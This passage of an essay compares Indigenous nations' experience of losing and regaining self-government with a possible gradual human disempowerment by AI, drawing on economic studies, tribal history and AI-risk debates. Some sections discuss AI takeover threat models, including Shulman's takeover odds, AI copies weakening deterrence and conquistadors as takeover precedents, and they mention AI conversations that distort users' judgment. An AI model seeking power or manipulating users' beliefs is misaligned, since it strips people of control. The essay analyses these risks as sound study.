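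The federal government still sets the total budget. IFMAT, an independent team that periodically reviews tribal forestry, found that tribes were taking on more of the work even though funding and staffing had fallen over two decades and were well below those of comparable public and private programmes. The government also keeps a say in how tribes use the land because it remains the trustee. A tribal forester told Tribal Business News that under an older agreement, 18 forestry functions still needed the Bureau's approval. Delays came from the Bureau's regional office, where a small staff dealt with about 48 tribes.

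Congress could also repeal the Act. Both parties long supported tribal self-determination, but Republican support in Congress had fallen sharply since the late 1990s, according to Cornell and Kalt's *American Indian Self-Determination* (2010).

Kalt credits self-government with an economic boom. Between 1989 and the late 2010s, real income per person rose by 61 percent among Native residents of reservations outside Alaska, compared with 17 percent for Americans in general. The poverty rate among reservation families with children fell from 47.3 to 23.5 percent. Incomes had fallen in the 1980s, when tribes mostly administered federal programmes with shrinking budgets. That timing fits the view that tribes needed real authority. But part of the later growth was probably a recovery from that fall, and tribal casinos spread in the same years. Kalt argues that casinos do not explain the growth,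 but comparing incomes before and after 1989 cannot show whether he is right.

### What the Harvard Project found

Tribes with similar legal powers have fared very differently. The Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development, which Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt helped to lead, began studying the reasons in 1987. Cornell and Kalt's *Sovereignty and Nation-Building* (1998) contrasts the Crow of Montana, who had some of the world's largest coal reserves but official unemployment of almost 60 percent, with the Mississippi Choctaw, who had few natural resources but employed several thousand outsiders.

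They argue that successful tribes share two things. The first is what they call de facto sovereignty, which is close to practical autonomy. A tribe lives with the results of a bad decision about its own forest, while a federal official generally does not, so the tribe has more reason to decide well. The second is capable institutions, including stable rules, independent courts, competent officials, and businesses that politicians do not run day to day.

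Cornell and Kalt (2003), in *Reloading the Dice*, tested part of this using 1989 data on 67 tribes. The table shows how much each form of government added to employment, after allowing for differences in resources, education and nearby job markets. The baseline is tribes that had no independent courts and let all adult members sit in the legislature.

| | All adults form the legislature | Elected council chooses the leader | Voters choose a strong leader |
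|---|---|---|---|
| **No independent courts** | Baseline | +10.8% | +14.9% |
| **Independent courts** | +5.0% | +15.8% | +19.9% |

They also asked the leaders of 18 tribes about 73 tribally owned businesses. Of those with independent managers, 34 of 39 (87 percent) made a profit, compared with 20 of 34 (59 percent) under council control. Their 1998 article, based on a larger survey, reports that independent businesses were four times as likely to be profitable. This probably refers to odds, since four times the probability would mean that fewer than a quarter of the council-run businesses made money. It is also unclear whether independence caused the profits, because a council may leave a profitable business alone and step in when one is failing.

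Cornell and Kalt add that institutions work better when they have "cultural match", meaning that they fit a people's own ideas of who should hold authority. The White Mountain Apache in Arizona and the Oglala Sioux at Pine Ridge in South Dakota adopted nearly identical constitutions under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, with a powerful leader and no independent courts. This fit the Apache tradition of following a single strong leader, but the Oglala had traditionally spread power among a council, four executives and a police force that could punish the executives. The Apache built successful businesses, while Pine Ridge became the poorest reservation in the country.

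The idea of cultural match is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Apache also had valuable timber and ski country, and it is easy to find a cultural match after learning which tribe succeeded. Cornell and Kalt do not recommend simply restoring old systems, since tribes now face different problems.

*Courting Economic Development* challenges the case for tribal courts. In 1953 Congress moved civil disputes on some reservations to state courts and left the rest with tribal courts. The paper reports that the two groups had similar economies at the time, but that reservations under state courts grew significantly more in the long run. The gap came from low incomes on the poorest reservations with tribal courts, and the paper attributes it to uncertainty about how courts would enforce contracts. This supports Cornell and Kalt's point that investors need reliable courts, but it also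 shows that a people can gain income by giving up a power. Higher income alone would not show that the trade was worthwhile, and the Menominee had regretted theirs within six months.

### Forestry and tribal control

Forestry offers a narrower test because timber has a price and either the Bureau or a tribe can do the same kind of work. In 1991, 214 reservations had 16 million acres of forest, producing more than $465 million in revenue, according to *Tribal Self-Governance and Forest Management at the Hoopa Valley Indian Reservation*. In *Bureaucrats and Indians*, Krepps and Caves (1992) treat the Bureau as an agent that sells timber for an owner but gets no share of the profits.

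One study compared 75 tribes, some of which had taken over forestry jobs under the 1975 Act. Tribes that had taken over more of these jobs got more timber per worker and better prices for it. This is some of the best evidence that control itself matters, because the tribes were managing the same forests under much the same federal law. But tribes chose whether to take over the jobs, and those with skilled foresters or valuable trees had more reason to. A tribe may also not want higher output, as was the case at the Menominee mill.

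### Bands that had to share a government

In the nineteenth century the government often put several independent bands of one tribe on the same reservation. Dippel (2014) found in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* that these reservations were 30 percent poorer than others a century later. The gap remained when he compared reservations of the same tribe, which largely rules out differences in language or culture as the explanation.

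Officials might still have combined bands in places that would have been poor anyway. Dippel therefore used differences in historical mining. Where miners wanted land, the government had more reason to squeeze bands onto fewer reservations, whatever the bands were like. This approach works only if old mines did not affect today's incomes in other ways, such as by polluting rivers or bringing railways.

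Dippel's explanation is that rival bands fought over the shared government, especially after tribes gained more authority in the 1970s. A thesis by Marra (2022), *Historical Wrongs and Socioeconomic Participation*, proposes instead that forced mixing left people distrustful of government in general. Turnout in presidential elections was 2 to 3 percentage points lower in counties containing reservations with forced mixing. White residents of these reservations did not have significantly lower incomes, and Marra argues that they should have if tribal politics were holding back the whole economy. However, tribal governments have limited authority over non-members and many white residents work elsewhere, which weakens this test.

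Forcing different groups to live together does not always do lasting harm. Spain resettled Indigenous Peruvians in the sixteenth century, and *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development* (Artiles, 2026) finds that diverse settlements do better today where their founders had a history of exchanging crops. In Montana, the Flathead Reservation brought together several tribes with weak political ties. They shared power through an elected council and independent courts, and Cornell and Kalt count them among their success stories.

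### Constitutions under the 1934 Act

The 1934 Act gave many tribes a standard form of government, often with clauses requiring federal approval. The economists Dustin Frye and Dominic Parker found that incomes later grew more slowly on the reservations of tribes that accepted the Act than on those of tribes that rejected it.

The tribes had voted on the Act, so those that rejected it may already have had stronger governments of their own. But according to Cornell and Kalt, officials in some early referendums counted people who stayed home as voting yes. Acceptance therefore depended partly on how votes were counted rather than on what members wanted, which makes the comparison slightly more reliable. Even so, the comparison cannot show whether federal supervision, the standard constitution or something else slowed growth.

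### Self-government and youth suicide in British Columbia

Self-government may affect more than income. In 1998 the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde published a study of youth suicide from 1987 to 1992 in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. The overall rate was several times the rate among other young people in the province, but more than half of the communities had no youth suicides.

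Chandler and Lalonde recorded which of six features each community had: a measure of self-government, a long-running land claim, control of its schools, control of health services, control of police and fire services, and a building for cultural activities. Communities with none of the six had about 138 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people, while those with all six had no youth suicides. The rate generally fell as the number of features rose, and the pattern held in data for later years.

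The zero suicide rate among communities with all six features is less certain than it seems, because there were few such communities and most were small. If they had 200 young people between them, even the highest rate would produce only 1.4 suicides on average over five years, with about a one in four chance of none. The steady decline in suicide rates as communities had more of the features is stronger evidence than the zero. But the study compared communities rather than individuals, so it cannot show that any particular young person was safer because the local council ran the school.

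### Whether stronger communities were already better off

All of these studies face the same difficulty. A community with trusted leaders and little conflict is more likely to win control of its school, and its young people would probably do better even without that control.

This can create a large income gap even if self-government has no effect. Suppose there are 50 strong communities with an average income of $20,000 and 50 weak ones with an average of $15,000. If 70 percent of the strong communities win self-government but only 20 percent of the weak ones do, the self-governing communities will average about $18,900 and the others about $16,400. A researcher who could not measure strength would wrongly attribute the difference of about $2,500 to self-government.

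Dippel's study handles this problem best, since the bands did not choose to be put together. But it measures the effect of a badly designed government, not of self-government. The Chandler and Lalonde study is the most vulnerable to the problem, because communities able to run six institutions might have had low suicide rates to begin with.

The Menominee provide a different kind of evidence because Congress imposed termination on them, so the same people can be compared before and after. The community itself did not suddenly weaken when termination took effect in 1961. But termination also brought new taxes and state regulations, and the timber market was poor, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage that followed came from losing self-government.

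A community's strength still matters if stronger communities are the ones that win power. This selection gives a people that wants to recover power later good reason to protect its organisations now. On the evidence, capable institutions probably help, and help most when the stronger party has left some authority to use, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Losing the ability to take over

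People who delegated most government to AI might keep the right to take it back but forget how to govern. The Menominee always owned their mill, but because the Bureau's managers ran it, few Menominee knew how to run it themselves. Cornell and Kalt call a similar condition institutional dependency, in which a tribe relies on someone else's rules and organisations to get anything done.

Attrition alone could make the public's right to take back an agency unusable, without any change in the law. Suppose an agency stops training staff and loses 5 percent of its experienced people each year to retirement and other jobs. After 14 years, fewer than half would be left. If restarting the agency by hand required half the original number, the public could no longer do it. Judges and legislators could lose their skills in the same way if they spent their careers approving drafts. The Menominee regained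 recognition within 13 years of losing it, when many people who remembered the old institutions were still alive.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that such a loss would reinforce itself. Officials would bypass human judgment because it was slow, human judgment would worsen from disuse, and bypassing it would then look even more sensible. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These figures come from assumed equations, not from any real government, so they illustrate the argument without being evidence for it.

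The evidence about individuals is better. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Some users had the model write entire messages to people close to them and appeared to send them word for word.

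The study also found that these conversations became more common over time and that users rated them more highly than others, which is more worrying for self-government. If people like handing over their judgment, we can't rely on customers or voters to object. However, the study measured the potential for harm and could not follow what happened to people afterwards. It also concerned private decisions, and a person who lets a chatbot write a difficult text message might still be an excellent judge.

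Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and was not significantly faster at the task. But assisted developers who asked for explanations did much better than those who just had the assistant write the code. Learning a programming tool for an hour or so is very different from learning to run a court, but both require learners to make some decisions themselves.

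### Using AI to govern better

AI could also make people better at governing themselves. Many tribal offices are tiny. The revenue office of the Rosebud Sioux once had a director and one assistant, and the director drove around the reservation to collect payments. With AI, an office that size could check a federal agency's figures, draft a mining code or prepare for a lawsuit against a much richer opponent. Ordinary citizens could use AI to check a proposed law.

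The Menominee badly needed this kind of help in 1954. Members at the April meeting asked what state jurisdiction would cost, but nobody gave them a full answer. One member proposed a committee to gather the facts, and the others ignored the suggestion. An AI assistant could have estimated the savings that evening, and the estimate might well have changed the vote.

But the Menominee had a lawyer to advise them, who told them that state control was coming anyway. That was a reasonable judgment, but it discouraged them from resisting. An AI adviser could also discourage people from resisting without any intention to deceive, especially if it came from the company whose powers they were voting on. People would be safer with advisers from several independent suppliers and enough knowledge of their own to notice bad advice.

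Help from AI also differs from skill because the supplier can withdraw it. A council that used AI to write good laws for twenty years might be helpless if it wanted to replace the AI. The 1975 Act suggests a way to reduce this danger. Kalt describes the contracts as training grounds for tribal officials, who learned to govern by running programmes with real budgets, even while Washington kept much of the control. People could likewise keep some courts, local councils and public services under human management, with AI explaining and checking the work but not doing all of it. These would often be slower and more expensive than fully automated ones, so a government under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to close them.

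## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike the officials who ran the Menominee mill and the settlers who wanted the Black Hills, AI systems are not human, and they arrive in a very different way. Some of these differences make people's position today look better than that of Indigenous nations, and others make it look worse.

### People make AI and start out stronger

AI developers choose what their systems learn from and which behaviour to reward, whereas Indigenous nations had no say in how settlers raised their own children. Developers can also test a system in thousands of staged situations, which nobody could do with a leader such as Andrew Jackson.

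Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that training makes a revolt much harder for AI than for any human conspiracy. A hostile system would have to keep producing work that its overseers rated highly, including plans for catching hostile systems. Whenever it failed to, training would push it towards what the overseers wanted. Shulman still put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, partly because people might have very little time to get the training right.

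The biggest difference in people's favour is that they can shape AI through training, but only a few people do the training. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička expects early choices about data and rules to leave "foundational imprints" that pass from one AI system to its successors. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, for example, and Elon Musk has promoted the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". The power to shape AI therefore does little to protect most people from the companies and governments that hold it.

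People also start out in control of the armies, power stations and data centres. That is an advantage, but many Indigenous nations had a similar one. Māori vastly outnumbered settlers in 1840. In 1621 the Wampanoag of New England could probably have destroyed the Plymouth colony, where about half the settlers had died over the winter. They allied with it instead, because an epidemic had weakened them and they wanted help against a rival nation, the Narragansett. Their children fought the colonists in 1675 and lost. Companies and governments that adopt AI to keep up with their rivals are making a similar choice, which may be just as reasonable in the short run.

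People today have much better warning than people had in 1621, when nobody could have known how many English settlers would follow. Anyone can now read forecasts of AI progress and check them against results.

### Disease

Introduced diseases killed a very large share of Indigenous people, in some places before many settlers had arrived. In 1520, during the Mexica (Aztec) war with the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés, smallpox reached the Mexica capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed the ruler who had succeeded Moctezuma. AI brings nothing comparable unless somebody uses it to release a disease on purpose, so people facing AI are in a better position in this respect than Indigenous peoples were.

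The Indigenous record may therefore overstate the danger of facing a party with better technology. Africa offers a rough check, because Africans had much more resistance to European diseases than Native Americans did, and malaria killed many of the Europeans who tried to move inland. Europeans traded on the African coast for about four centuries but conquered most of the interior only after 1880, when they had quinine and far better guns. The conquest took about thirty years. Freedom from epidemics seems to have delayed the conquest of African states for a long time, but most of them still fell once the gap in weapons grew wide enough.

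### Shared needs, families and moral appeals

Settlers and Indigenous people needed the same things to stay alive. This caused conflict over the same river valleys, but it also meant settlers had to keep the country fit for human life. AI systems need electricity and cooling rather than crops and clean air. They might have less interest in any particular valley, but they would also have less reason to keep the planet habitable. On balance, this difference probably makes people's position worse.

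Many fur traders also married into Native families, which gave those families relatives among the traders with a personal stake in their welfare. People can become attached to AI too. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. But such bonds give people a reason to side with AI, not necessarily the reverse.

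AI systems learn from human writing, so they may understand a moral appeal better than many settlers did, but they would not necessarily act on it. Moral arguments could also favour the stronger party. Duvenaud suggested in the interview with Wiblin that a few people living comfortably on an acre of land might come to seem "criminally decadent" if the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. Settlers similarly claimed that hunters had no right to keep land that could feed many more farmers.

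### Copies and speed

The settler population of the United States doubled about every 25 years between 1780 and 1870. If the number of AI workers doubled every six months, it would grow by the same factor in less than two years. Native nations had several generations to acquire guns and horses, form alliances and learn how settler governments worked, and even that was often not enough time. Courts and legislatures would have far less time to react to AI.

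Copying could also weaken deterrence. Every settler who joined an attack on a village risked being killed. Shulman points out that an AI system might not care if people destroyed some of its copies, as long as others survived to pursue the same goals. In the leverage inequality, the attacker's loss from coercion would then be much smaller for the AI than for human attackers.

Bargaining with an AI system is also harder because a company may replace it within months, and the new system may not keep the old one's promises. Tribes had the same problem with new administrations in Washington, but those usually came at least four years apart.

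The speed of AI and the ease of copying it have some advantages for people. Researchers can study one copy of an AI system and learn about all the others. Anyone with an internet connection can use much of the technology that might threaten them, whereas Māori took decades to build up their supply of muskets.

### Outsiders and later generations

Indigenous nations recovered powers largely because later generations of the majority thought their ancestors had done wrong. Australia's High Court recognised native title two centuries after settlement, and the US Supreme Court recognised the Creek reservation more than a century after Oklahoma became a state. Foreign opinion sometimes helped too, because governments disliked looking cruel or dishonest.

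If AI systems controlled every major country, humans might have no foreign public to appeal to, and no younger, more sympathetic generation within the dominant group. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, says that cultures often change radically because older generations die. It says this is unlikely to happen with advanced AI, since people may live much longer, and gives that as a reason to doubt that people would come to accept their own replacement. But the end of generational turnover would also remove one of the main ways in which dominant groups have changed their minds.

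New AI systems might replace old ones, but they could inherit the old systems' attitudes if those systems trained them. In this respect, people would be worse off than Indigenous nations, unless they had already built sympathy into the first systems or kept some countries and companies independent.

### When the stronger party is human

An AI-empowered company or government would be run by people, who have families, care about their reputations and eventually die. The table gives a rough judgement of how each difference affects people's position compared with that of Indigenous nations.

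| Difference | Facing AI systems acting for themselves | Facing an AI-empowered actor |
|---|---|---|
| People can shape AI's aims | Better, if training works | Little help to people outside the actor's control room |
| People start out stronger | Better | Better, while the actor still needs workers, customers or votes |
| AI does not bring epidemics | Better | Better |
| Shared needs, families and moral appeals | Probably worse | Similar or better |
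| Copying and speed | Worse | Worse |
| Outside audience and later generations | Worse | Similar, unless one actor controls everything |

The closer resemblance between settlers and AI-empowered actors is not very reassuring. Like those actors, settlers had consciences and grandchildren, but most of the land was gone before either helped Indigenous peoples much.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that if AI is aligned, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It argues that if people can make AI do what its owners want, the income from AI will go to human owners, and the heads of the leading companies and states will have truthful advisers to warn them before they lose control. These leaders would also be few enough to make a deal with one another.

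Jan Kulveit replied that the person officially in charge of an institution often has little control over it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name and descends from the officials who collected royal customs in the thirteenth century. Medieval kings could spend much of that revenue as they chose, but Charles III cannot. AI systems that served a government as an institution might likewise leave its human leaders with little to do beyond signing documents.

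Kulveit's example shows that leaders can lose control of their own institutions, but that loss took centuries and strong pressure from others who wanted that control. It is less clear who would take power from a president whose AI systems obeyed only the president. The dispute matters less than it seems for ordinary citizens, because they lose their power in both accounts.

### Aristocrats and kings

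Some groups have lost power and still lived very well. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land, had the best political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, but Duvenaud points out that they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings went from claiming absolute power to performing ceremonies. Duvenaud fears that people could become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they do not understand, but says he has no conclusive argument that they could not keep even a small, permanent share of the income.

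The comparison with aristocrats and industrialists fits AI better than the Indigenous one does in one respect. Industrialists made their fortunes under laws that aristocrats had largely written, and AI companies are developing under human law. The Cherokee, by contrast, faced people who had a separate legal system and placed the Cherokee outside it.

But the people who displaced the aristocrats were human, and many wanted to join the aristocracy. Rich industrialists bought country estates, sought titles and married their daughters to lords. AI systems would have no obvious reason to do the same. English aristocrats were also unusually lucky to decline in comfort. Revolutionaries in France and Russia took the land of many nobles and killed some of them.

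A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose power smoothly either. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI of France was executed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers more willingly because they had seen what could happen to a king who refused. On this view, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere.

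The same reader suggested that persuasion also mattered, though less than the threat of revolution. The best writers were mostly commoners, and they convinced some aristocrats that ordinary people deserved more power. AI could persuade people to give up power in the same way. But the French court had to put up with Voltaire because it had few writers of its own who were as witty, whereas AI could write wittily for every side. The reader thought people might still argue their side effectively even if they paid for only 1 percent of what AI wrote.

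Most people today are glad that the aristocrats lost power, because nearly everyone else gained. If AI systems had experiences that mattered morally, someone could make the same argument for humanity's decline. Indigenous history is a reason to be wary of that argument, because settlers also believed that their gains justified what other people lost.

### Resistance and uneven change

Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what happens when technology upsets a society. People interpret the change, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people AI displaces may also be highly skilled, which would make it easier for them to organise.

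According to Jedlička, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse. A fuller account would include loops that slow it down, such as layoffs that lead to protests and then to regulation. A "global and permanent" loss of power would also have to happen under very different institutions. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies.

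Jedlička also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect an enormous leap in AI. The upheaval could come before the leap and might even prevent it. Predicting that people will lose control could therefore help them keep it, by frightening them into acting.

This is a fair criticism of any account in which people simply watch their power disappear. But Indigenous nations fought wars, formed alliances, went to court and lobbied governments, and many still lost most of their land. The Luddites' direct effect was also short-lived. Resistance makes the loss of power less smooth and can change the outcome, as Red Cloud's war did for a few years, but it is weak evidence that the weaker party will keep its power. Jedlička partly accepts this, noting that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that past escapes from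 dangerous technology may have been partly due to luck.

### Zabel's comparison of three conquests

In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel, who has funded work on AI risk, looked for lessons in the experiences of the Mexica, Māori and Aboriginal Australians. Even with centuries of hindsight, she found it very hard to say what Moctezuma should have done. He did not know who the Spaniards were, how many more would come or whom they represented. Killing Cortés might have bought time or provoked a worse attack.

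The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, allied with Cortés. In return they later got relief from some tribute, better jobs than other Indigenous groups got, and the right to carry arms. One reader thought this showed that allying quickly was a robust strategy, because the Spanish respected law and mainly wanted trade and recognition of their king. Zabel replied that they also wanted gold and forced labour, and that Cortés had invaded without the king's approval, so the Mexica could hardly have known what to expect.

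The Tlaxcalans' gains also depended on others' defeat. If every nation had offered Cortés an alliance, he would have needed each one less. A company or country that sided early with a powerful AI might similarly do well while making things worse for everyone else.

Zabel thinks Māori fared noticeably better than Aboriginal Australians for several reasons. They quickly acquired firearms, built strong fortifications and had leaders with whom the British could negotiate. Britain also colonised New Zealand about fifty years later, when its treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment and a humanitarian movement had gained influence. From this Zabel concludes that a weaker party should:

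- adopt the stronger party's technology quickly
- coordinate well
- show that it could impose costs, preferably without violence that invites revenge
- learn as much as it can about the stronger party, including its internal divisions

The advice is sensible, but comparing Māori with Aboriginal Australians cannot show which part of it mattered, because Māori had the advantage in muskets, chiefs and timing all at once. Zabel also read only briefly about New Zealand and Australia, and asked AI systems for help. Learning about the stronger party seems the safest recommendation, and people can study AI systems far more closely than Moctezuma could study Cortés.

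### A small and biased sample

Hundreds of Indigenous nations have lived under settler states, but they do not provide hundreds of separate tests. When Congress adopted allotment or termination, it changed the rules for many tribes at once. The four countries also copied one another. Canadian and Australian judges drew on John Marshall's opinions when they recognised Aboriginal title in 1973 and 1992, so the later rulings are not independent evidence that courts eventually recognise Indigenous title.

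Nations that survived are also much easier to study. The Beothuk of Newfoundland mostly avoided Europeans, lost access to the coast and its food, and had no known survivors after 1829. Anyone working from a list of present-day nations would miss this example of how badly avoidance can turn out.

Studying only the nations that survived can make a dangerous strategy look like the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 nations fight and 100 sign treaties. Of those that fight, 80 are destroyed, 15 survive and govern themselves, and 5 survive without self-government. Of those that sign, 20 are destroyed, 40 survive and govern themselves, and 40 survive without self-government. Among the survivors, 75 percent of the fighters govern themselves, compared with 50 percent of the signers. If we include the destroyed nations, the figures fall to 15 percent of the fighters and 40 percent of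 the signers.

Writers can also choose the cases that suit them. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three European conquerors to suggest how an AI might seize power, while warning that such cases prove nothing about AI. Starting with the Navajo Nation or the English aristocracy would give a more hopeful picture. Because the cases are selected, they are better evidence of how a protection can fail than of how often it will.

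### Indigenous views of AI and of the comparison

Some Indigenous scholars object to the way other people use their history. In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, asked four scholars in Indigenous studies what its scientists should know about making contact. In the reply, published as *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*, Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) questioned the idea, rooted in colonial violence, of "advanced civilizations" meeting less advanced ones. A society that excels at one thing, such as sending signals across space, need not be ahead in anything else. William Lempert added that films about alien invasion project the habits of colonisers onto beings nobody has met.

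The scholars were writing about aliens, but their objection also applies to AI. People who expect AI systems to behave like settlers may be describing themselves. The expectation has more basis for AI than for aliens, because AI systems learn from human writing and companies build them under intense competition, but it is still a guess. Predicting how AI-empowered actors will behave takes much less guesswork, because they are human.

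The scholars also felt that nobody had listened. Kim TallBear, one of the four, said some of the scientists talked among themselves during the presentation, according to Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022). The researchers did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. An interview in Scientific American's *Cultural Bias Distorts the Search for Alien Life* includes a related objection from the scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who argue that decolonisation is a real process and should not become a metaphor for something else.

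A comparison with AI can easily treat conquest as a finished story that mainly serves to warn everyone else, although the conquered nations still have governments, lawsuits and land claims. It can also treat humanity as a single group that is about to lose control for the first time. The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the premise that economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well, which poorly describes the system that took the Black Hills from the Lakota. The historical evidence is still useful, but these problems are a good reason to ask Indigenous governments for advice as well as examples.

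Much Indigenous writing on AI is about harm that is already happening. Kiki King, writing for an Indigenous land trust, calls AI a colonial force in *AI is Anti-Indigenous, Emerging as the New Colonial Force* (2026) and denies that it is intelligent at all. That denial is hard to reconcile with what current systems can do, but companies can use AI to take people's land, water or knowledge whether or not it is intelligent. Carlson and Worrell (2026), in *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'*, report on research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and challenge the common assumption that everyone will inevitably adopt AI. On that view, people should keep a real choice to refuse a technology.

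Other writers want to help shape AI. In Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga considers a colleague's question of whether AI is a revolution or a new coloniser. Whaanga worries that it could speed up the loss of Indigenous languages, and finds that international statements of AI principles rarely discuss Indigenous rights. But Whaanga thinks AI could support Indigenous knowledge if Indigenous people help set the rules. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) describe Indigenous-led projects in AI and data science that are trying to do this.

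Being invited to the discussion does not guarantee influence. An article from Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, describes representatives leaving meetings on technology feeling that industry leaders had "patted [them] on the head". The same article calls AI experts' fears of an existential threat well founded, so people can take present harms seriously without dismissing future ones.

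Some nations are already making their own rules for AI. Native Business reports that in August 2024 the Cherokee Nation adopted a policy that requires fluent speakers to support any use of AI involving the Cherokee language. A committee oversees how the nation's government uses AI. Indigenous Data Alliance's *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026) lists among its resources a new technical standard for recording where Indigenous peoples' data comes from. The standard is only a recommended practice, so developers can ignore it, and the Cherokee policy cannot recover text that companies have already collected. Both will matter more if AI developers still need something that only these nations can supply, such as new recordings by fluent speakers.
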